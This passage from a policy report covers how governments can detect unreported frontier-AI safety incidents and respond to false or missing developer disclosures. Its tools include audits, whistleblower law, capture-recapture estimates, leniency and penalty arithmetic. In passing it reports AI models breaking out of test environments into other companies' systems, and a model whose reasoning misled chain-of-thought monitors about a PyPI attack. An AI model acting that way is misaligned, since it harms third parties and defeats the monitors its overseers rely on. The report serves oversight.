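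Other governments may have evidence from their own tests, as UK AISI did. Auditors can search a developer's records more thoroughly. METR's agreement with Anthropic covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information. It runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it.

Auditors who rely on AI to read transcripts can be misled. Anthropic found that new monitors that read a model's chain of thought would have missed the PyPI attack, because Mythos 5's reasoning led them to classify it as having no real consequences. Auditors should therefore check network records, which show where the data went regardless of the model's reasoning.

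Some agencies can compel answers rather than rely on these people to volunteer them. In October 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible breaches of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that the FTC wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported that later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

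The FTC is using its existing power to investigate unfair or deceptive practices, so it does not have to show that a "critical safety incident" took place. Internal emails from July could also show what a company knew before it wrote its public account. But the FTC's case concerns consumers, so the commission may have little reason to ask about a failure that no customer could have encountered. The FTC can share what it collects with other law enforcement agencies that promise to keep the material confidential. California's attorney general could qualify, but CAISI probably could not, because it does not enforce laws.

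### What employees can safely report

An employee may be the only person outside management who knows that an incident happened and that the company did not report it. SB 53 prohibits a developer from using a contract or policy to stop a "covered employee" from reporting to the state attorney general, a federal authority or the right people inside the company, and from retaliating against an employee who does. These protections apply when the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous way to report internally.

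Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* points out that the protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who happened to discover a break-in might not qualify, and Irregular's staff would not.

The narrow definition of an incident weakens the whistleblower protection further. To be protected, a Google employee who told the attorney general about the May break-ins would have had to argue that they revealed a catastrophic danger, because Google had probably not broken SB 53 by keeping quiet. California's older whistleblower law might have been more useful, since it protects employees who report suspected violations of other laws, such as those against hacking.

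A report may also reach an office that can do little about it. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to act on a danger unless someone has broken the law, and that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. It also calls the $10,000 penalty for violating the whistleblower protections meagre. New York's amended law, set out in the New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, has no whistleblower section.

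Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees and contractors who report security vulnerabilities or violations of federal law involving AI, and would stop companies from making workers sign those rights away. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027.

Confidentiality agreements can still deter employees whom the law protects, because few want to test a contract in court. SB 53's list of outside recipients also does not include foreign governments, so an employee in San Francisco who called UK AISI could not rely on the law's protection. The simplest remedy is for developers to release their staff from these agreements in writing when they speak to government officials. Anthropic has already allowed its staff to share confidential information with METR, and a government could ask every developer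 to allow the same with the government's own officials.

### Estimating how many incidents are missing

Once a recipient has a second list of incidents, it can estimate how many are on neither list. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count fish. They catch some, mark them and put them back, and later check what share of a new catch is marked.

Suppose a developer lists 24 incidents, victims, hosting companies and employees together list 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The developer therefore knew about 10 of the 15 incidents that others reported, or two-thirds. If it also lists two-thirds of all incidents, its 24 are two-thirds of the total:

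estimated total = 24 × 15 / 10 = 36

The two lists together contain 24 + 15 − 10 = 29 different incidents, so about seven are probably missing from both. Chance matters a lot with such short lists, and a standard 95% range for the total would run from the 29 known incidents to about 44. The five incidents that only outsiders listed are much firmer evidence, because the official can ask the developer about each one.

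Matching the lists can be difficult. The OECD's online monitor of AI incidents has two entries for what appears to be the same break-in by a Meta model. The OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) reports that the model altered another company's systems, but its *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) reports no damage. An official could easily count them as two incidents. Missing two of the ten matches in this way would raise the estimate from 36 to 45.

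The method also assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that an incident on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. This is rarely true, because a conspicuous incident tends to attract everyone's attention. Suppose there were really 60 incidents, 20 conspicuous and 40 quiet:

| | Conspicuous (20) | Quiet (40) | Total (60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the developer's list | 16 | 8 | 24 |
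| On the outsiders' list | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| Expected on both | 9.6 | 0.6 | about 10 |

The official would see the same counts of 24, 15 and 10, and would again estimate 36 incidents, although 24 more had taken place. The lists overlap mainly because both contain the conspicuous incidents, which makes the developer's list look more complete than it is. Estimating the numbers of conspicuous and less conspicuous incidents separately would help if there were enough of each.

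The estimate will also be too low if the developer adds incidents after reading about them in the press, so the recipient should collect the developer's list before showing the developer anyone else's. The estimate can be too high if employees report only what they think the company is hiding, because the lists then overlap too little. For AI incidents, an estimate that is too low is probably the larger danger, since some failures leave no trace that either side would notice. It is therefore safer to treat 36 as a rough minimum.

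Anthropic's two searches were far from independent, because both used AI to look through the company's own transcripts. The second could easily have missed the same kinds of incident as the first. The much wider search found no other incidents, which is reassuring, but a list from hosting companies would be a better test.

### Leniency for prompt reporters

Developers might report more incidents if they did not expect to be punished for it. The best-known precedent comes from aviation. In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly avoided crashing. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA.

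The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a confidential reporting system in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could punish them, so NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over the reports in 1976. NASA removes names before it shares what it learns. The FAA can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it waives the penalty if the pilot reported the mistake within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations, or pilots with another violation in the previous five years.

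Irregular's tests had a similar problem. If the first developer to notice the open internet connection had been able to report it safely, a government could have warned the others within days. But a pilot who reports to NASA is one of hundreds of thousands, while there are so few frontier developers that competitors could often guess who had filed a report. Anonymity would therefore protect AI developers less, and they would need a clearer promise about penalties.

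The main objection is that leniency could excuse carelessness. Katie Moussouris, whose firm helps companies manage software vulnerabilities, told Osmonbekov she was "taken aback" by how long the developers took to detect such behaviour. Anthropic acknowledged that checking the internet connections beforehand and monitoring the tests live could have prevented the break-ins or made them less likely. The companies its models attacked had not agreed to take part in any experiment, and a regulator's leniency should not stop them from suing.

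Leniency would also do little about incidents that a developer does not think it needs to report. Google said it stayed silent because its model had behaved properly. A broader definition of an incident would have changed that reasoning, but a promise of lighter penalties would not.

Limited leniency still seems worthwhile. The regulator could waive penalties for an honest mistake if the developer reported it within 72 hours of discovering it, preserved its logs and told the victims. It should not waive them for a second incident with the same cause. After July 2026, every frontier developer had reason to check whether its sealed test environments were really sealed, so a developer that let a model out the same way in December would have a much weaker claim to leniency.

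## Responding to discrepancies and making honesty pay

Leniency helps when a developer reports its own failure, but an official will often find the problem first. Suppose a company's signed list for November contains three internal models. In February the company launches a fourth, and says in the announcement that its engineers have relied on the model since October. Either the list or the announcement is wrong, and the official has to find out which before deciding whether anyone deserves punishment.

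### The order of response

The official should first write to the company for an explanation, asking questions narrow enough to answer from records: did the model meet the conditions for the November list, and if so, when, and why did the list omit it? Five working days is enough time to look this up. The letter should not accuse anyone, and the official need not reveal all the evidence. If a contractor's invoice also mentions the model, for example, the official can hold it back and check whether the company's answer agrees with it.

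The same letter should ask the company to preserve its job logs, the model's weights, and any drafts and messages about the list. Automatic deletion can destroy them within weeks. SB 53's five-year retention rule covers the full text of redacted documents but not logs. If the company also sends a cryptographic fingerprint of its logs that day, the official can detect any later edits. In a US federal matter, anyone who destroys records to obstruct an agency risks up to 20 years in prison.

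Next, the official should widen the sample, starting with the lists for earlier quarters and other claims from the same team. One error is weak evidence of how many others there are. If a random sample of 20 records contains one wrong record, the true error rate could be from about 0.1% to 25%. If another 100 records contain one more error, the range shrinks to between about 0.2% and 6%.

If the explanation and the records still disagree, the official should inspect the company and interview the people who compiled the list. An inspection is expensive, but by this stage the official knows where to look. Agreeing on the right to inspect beforehand helps, because a company caught in a false declaration may refuse access, as North Korea did when it closed two sites to inspectors.

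The company should then correct the record with a dated statement, and the recipient should keep both versions. The recipient also has to revise any of its conclusions that relied on the November list and tell other agencies that received the list about the correction. This is necessary even if nobody at the company did anything wrong.

Sanctions come last because their size should depend on what the earlier steps found. Protective measures may need to come first. If the fourth model might be dangerous, the official should ask the company to restrict it immediately, before investigating the list. Each step also needs a deadline and a named person who decides on the next one, to avoid delays like the one at Silicon Valley Bank, which failed while its supervisors were still drafting an agreement.

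California took similar steps with OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in August 2026, and at the end of September his office demanded information from the company (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 15 November the state sued, alleging that OpenAI had misled and endangered the public by knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (*It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). No court has ruled on those allegations yet. SB 53 did not cover the break-in, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

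### Telling an error from concealment

The direction of the errors is a clue to whether they are honest. If honest mistakes are equally likely to make a company look better or worse, the chance that at least nine out of ten will make it look better is about 1%. But honest mistakes can also lean in the company's favor. Staff tend to recheck a bad result and accept a good one, so more of the mistakes in the company's favor go uncorrected. Omitting a model also nearly always makes a company look less risky, whatever the reason.

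The official learns more by finding out who knew. If the declaration lists three models but the engineers' dashboard and an early draft listed four, somebody removed one, and the official can ask who and why. If every internal list also had three, the company probably had the wrong count itself before it reported it to the government.

The company's reaction is further evidence. A company that made an honest mistake can usually explain how it happened and will often find related mistakes when it looks. Concealment is more likely if the explanation changes whenever the official produces a new document, or if the company corrects only what the official has already proved.

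Some companies do not yet know the answer to an official's question. According to *Deviant Machines* (2026), OpenAI's monitors covered only 20% of samples in the runs behind two of its reported cases, and the company has said reviewing its logs of agent activity will take months. Even victims, who have little reason to hide anything, can undercount. Hugging Face's first automated scan found only a quarter of the secrets it later recovered by replicating the attacker's decoding. An official should therefore accept "we don't know yet" if the company also states how much it has searched and when it will finish.

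If officials treated every error as fraud, developers would disclose less. Suppose each figure in a declaration has a 1% chance of containing an honest mistake. The chance of at least one error is about 10% in a declaration with 10 figures and about 63% in one with 100. A company that expected a fine for any error would have good reason to send the shorter declaration.

A reader of the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's New AI Law, Does* made a similar objection, arguing that the law's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk gives companies a reason to avoid the subject. The objection has some force for interviews and blog posts, which are voluntary. It is weaker for the reports that the law requires, and the law also exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances.

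### What the law punishes

Under *18 U.S. Code § 1001*, anyone who knowingly and wilfully makes a materially false statement in a matter within the US government's jurisdiction can go to prison for up to five years. This applies even if the speaker is not under oath and has no duty to speak. An executive who signs a letter to CAISI knowing it is false could therefore commit a crime, even though the company's agreement with CAISI is voluntary. This law would generally not cover a false letter to UK AISI, because the recipient is a foreign government.

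The law is much more lenient about silence, and punishes concealing a material fact only if the person had a legal duty to disclose it. In the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Safavian* (2008), a federal official had asked for ethics advice about a golf trip without mentioning that he was helping the host with government properties. Prosecutors argued that someone who starts answering the government's questions must disclose everything relevant. The appeals court disagreed and reversed the concealment convictions because no specific rule had required him to disclose that help.

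A recipient can create a duty to disclose, even in a voluntary process. In the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Bowser* (2020), a congressional ethics office had asked a congressman's chief of staff for all communications with a consultant. Bowser left out emails from a personal account and signed certificates that the response was complete. The court upheld the concealment conviction because the form specified the information and warned that § 1001 applied. CAISI could do the same by naming exactly what it wants and asking for a signed certificate of completeness that cites § 1001. Courts outside Washington might not follow the ruling, but the certificate would still be useful, because a company that signed "no other model met the conditions" while knowing of one would have made a false statement as well as omitting information.

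The company could still decline to answer. *Less Isn't Always More* (Ammons and Burton, 2019) discusses the case of Gregory Craig, who omitted some of his media contacts when the Justice Department asked about his work for Ukraine. The judge distinguished hiding facts that a disclosure law requires from staying silent when an agency makes a polite request. The judge let the concealment charge go ahead, but Craig was acquitted at trial.

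Safavian had also written that the host had "no business" before his agency. He argued that people in government contracting use the phrase to mean having no contract. The appeals court agreed that literal truth would be a complete defence to that charge, and ordered a new trial because the jury had not heard an expert on the phrase's meaning. A developer could claim that it understood a model "in use" to mean one that customers were using. A request that defines its terms makes this defence much harder.

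The European Commission's *Article 101* lets the Commission fine a company for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, whether intentionally or negligently. The Commission must first give the company its preliminary findings and a chance to respond, and the EU's Court of Justice can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Misleading replies to national authorities carry a lower maximum fine of €7.5 million or 1% of turnover (Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XII*), but the Commission supervises the developers of frontier models itself.

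California and New York ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it. The text of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), does not limit the ban to required reports, so it could cover a voluntary letter to CAISI. Large developers can also face penalties for failing to send a required report or to follow their own safety frameworks. Only the state attorney general can sue for these penalties.

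California cut its maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million during the passage of SB 53, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. New York cut its maximum fines by 90%. They had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

| Law | State of mind | Maximum penalty | Does it cover voluntary disclosure? |
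|---|---|---|---|
| US § 1001 | Knowing and wilful | Five years in prison; for a company, a fine of $500,000 or twice the gain or loss, if larger | Yes for false statements; for silence, only with a specific duty to disclose |
| EU Article 101 | Intentional or negligent | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Clearly covers replies to formal requests; less clearly anything volunteered |
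| California SB 53 | Exempts reasonable statements made in good faith | $1 million per violation | Apparently, if the statement concerns catastrophic risk |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Same exemption | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | Apparently, on the same condition |

### When hiding pays

A company that cares only about money will be honest if the expected penalty for hiding something is larger than the gain:

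chance of detection × penalty > gain from hiding

With a $1 million fine and a 20% chance of detection, the expected penalty is $200,000, so the fine deters only gains below that amount. The 20% has to be the chance that the state both detects and proves a violation. If the state detected 20% of violations but could prove only half of those, the chance would be 10% and the fine would deter only gains below $100,000.

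These are tiny sums for a leading developer. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing reported by Fortune. At that rate, it takes in $200,000 in about a minute and a half and $1 million in about eight minutes.

Suppose a company of that size could hide a weakness to avoid a launch delay that would cost it 1% of a quarter's revenue, or $170 million. A $1 million fine would not deter it even if detection were certain. At a 20% chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed $850 million. The EU's limit could just reach that level, since 3% of $30 billion in annual turnover is $900 million. But European fines must be proportionate, so a company might reasonably expect to pay much less than the maximum.

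The state limits apply per violation, which helps a little. If courts treated every quarterly summary that omitted a model as a separate violation, hiding a model for a year could cost a company $4 million in California and $10 million in New York. A bill introduced in the US Senate in September 2026 would allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*). If the bill covered hidden models, the penalty for a year could reach $91 million. A daily penalty also gives the company a reason to disclose the model sooner.

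By the formula, the federal option of a fine worth twice the gain deters lying only if the chance of detection is above 50%. The fine grows with the company's profit from lying, so it seems to address the problem of scale.

An agency usually cannot raise the maximum fine, but it can improve its chance of detecting a lie. Raising that chance from 20% to 40% has the same effect in the formula as doubling the fine, and it also uncovers more honest errors.

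The formula leaves out several costs that may matter more to a company than the fine:

- **Reputation.** Customers and investors may leave a company that lied about safety, but only if they find out. Secrecy terms should therefore let the recipient announce a proven false declaration.
- **Contracts.** A government can stop buying from a company it no longer trusts, and the lost sales could easily exceed $1 million.
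- **Personal liability.** The executive who signs a false declaration risks prison but receives only a small part of the company's gain. This is a strong reason to require a named signatory.
- **Future trust.** A company caught lying can expect closer checks for years, including on statements that are true.

The same arithmetic applies to a company that discovers an old mistake of its own. If it thinks the official has a 20% chance of finding the mistake, and the fine would be $1 million, staying quiet has an expected cost of $200,000. It will come forward only if doing so costs less than that. Prompt corrections of honest mistakes should therefore carry no fine, and the official should thank the company for them. Deliberate lies are harder to handle, because a full pardon would let a company lie until discovery seemed likely and then confess. Confessing should still reduce the fine, but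 by less the longer the company waits.

### When silence gives a company away

Penalties would matter less if a recipient could treat silence as an admission. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed when this works. Suppose every developer has tested its best model for a dangerous ability and can prove its score. The scores are spread evenly from 0 (harmless) to 100. Disclosure is voluntary, but everyone knows the scores exist.

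If all the companies stay silent, an official can only assume the average score, 50. A company that scored 20 will reveal its score to look safer, and so will every other company below 50. The official now knows that the silent companies scored between 50 and 100, and assumes 75. Those below 75 then have a reason to disclose, which raises the official's estimate again. Economists call this process unravelling, and it continues until only the worst company has nothing to gain from disclosure, so the official can assume that a silent company has the worst possible score.

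Ronald Dye showed in 1985 why voluntary disclosure can stop halfway. Suppose that 20 of 100 companies never ran the test, and the official cannot tell which ones. A company with a bad score can now hide among them. If higher scores are worse, then in equilibrium the roughly 25 companies that scored above about 69 stay silent. Their average score is about 85. The models of the 20 untested companies would average 50 if tested, which brings the average for the whole silent group to 69. The official cannot fairly assume a worse score than that for a silent company, so one that scored 95 looks much safer than it is.

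The more companies might have nothing to report, the more can hide:

| Companies with no result | Score above which the others stay silent | Share of tested companies that hide |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0% |
| 10% | 76 | 24% |
| 20% | 69 | 31% |
| 50% | 59 | 41% |

Undeclared models are a severe case of Dye's problem. An official who does not know whether a company has another model learns nothing from the company not mentioning one. METR's early 2026 review had a similar weakness, since companies could withdraw without public notice.

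Evidence from other markets also suggests that unravelling is often incomplete. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) reviews evidence that sellers disclose selectively, delay bad news or make information too complicated to follow. When nutrition labels were voluntary, makers of healthier food were more likely to use them than makers of less healthy food. Mandatory labels made the bad attributes visible and changed what people bought.

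A recipient can restore some of the pressure by requiring an answer even when there is nothing to report. Each quarter, every developer would state whether it had an undisclosed model above the threshold. It would also have to run the specified test, so that it could not avoid a bad score by never measuring. The recipient would then see when a developer refused to answer, and could try to disprove a false "none". Under a voluntary agreement with CAISI, a knowingly false "none" could also be a crime.

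### A recipient that cannot punish

UK AISI cannot fine a developer or demand its records, but it can decide what to say about the company. If a discrepancy remains unexplained, UK AISI can limit its conclusion to the model it tested and state that it could not confirm the company's list. It can also refuse to let the company advertise the testing as a sign of safety. For both responses, it needs only an agreement with the company that permits them.

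The government can offer benefits to companies that answer its questions well, such as faster reviews, early warnings about attacks or fewer repeat checks. These benefits should depend on how complete and accurate the answers are, not how reassuring, because a company that reports an alarming test result has done what the government asked.

A recipient may also be able to refer a serious case to an agency with stronger powers, such as the EU AI Office or a state attorney general. The secrecy terms have to allow such referrals, and companies should know they are possible before disclosing anything. California's law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body, so CAISI should check that its agreements do not accidentally block state enforcement.

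The main objection to these measures is that threats end cooperation. A developer can leave a voluntary agreement, and a testing centre that passes everything to prosecutors will soon be told very little. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Anthropic offered the US government more access after the June export controls, but it could not simply walk away. A British institute without that leverage could not count on the same response.

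The objection applies more strongly to penalties for bad news than to penalties for lying. A developer that plans to tell the truth loses little from a rule against knowingly false statements, as long as it trusts the recipient to recognise an honest mistake. The rule may even help it by making it harder for rivals to win approval with false assurances. Some companies might respond by answering fewer questions, but published counts of refusals would reveal this.

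Separating the testers from the people who impose penalties is one way to preserve trust. The agreement could state that testers will refer only three things to an enforcement agency: knowingly false statements, destroyed records and immediate dangers to the public. A developer deciding how to answer a question would then know that a poor test score or a promptly corrected mistake would normally stay with the testers.
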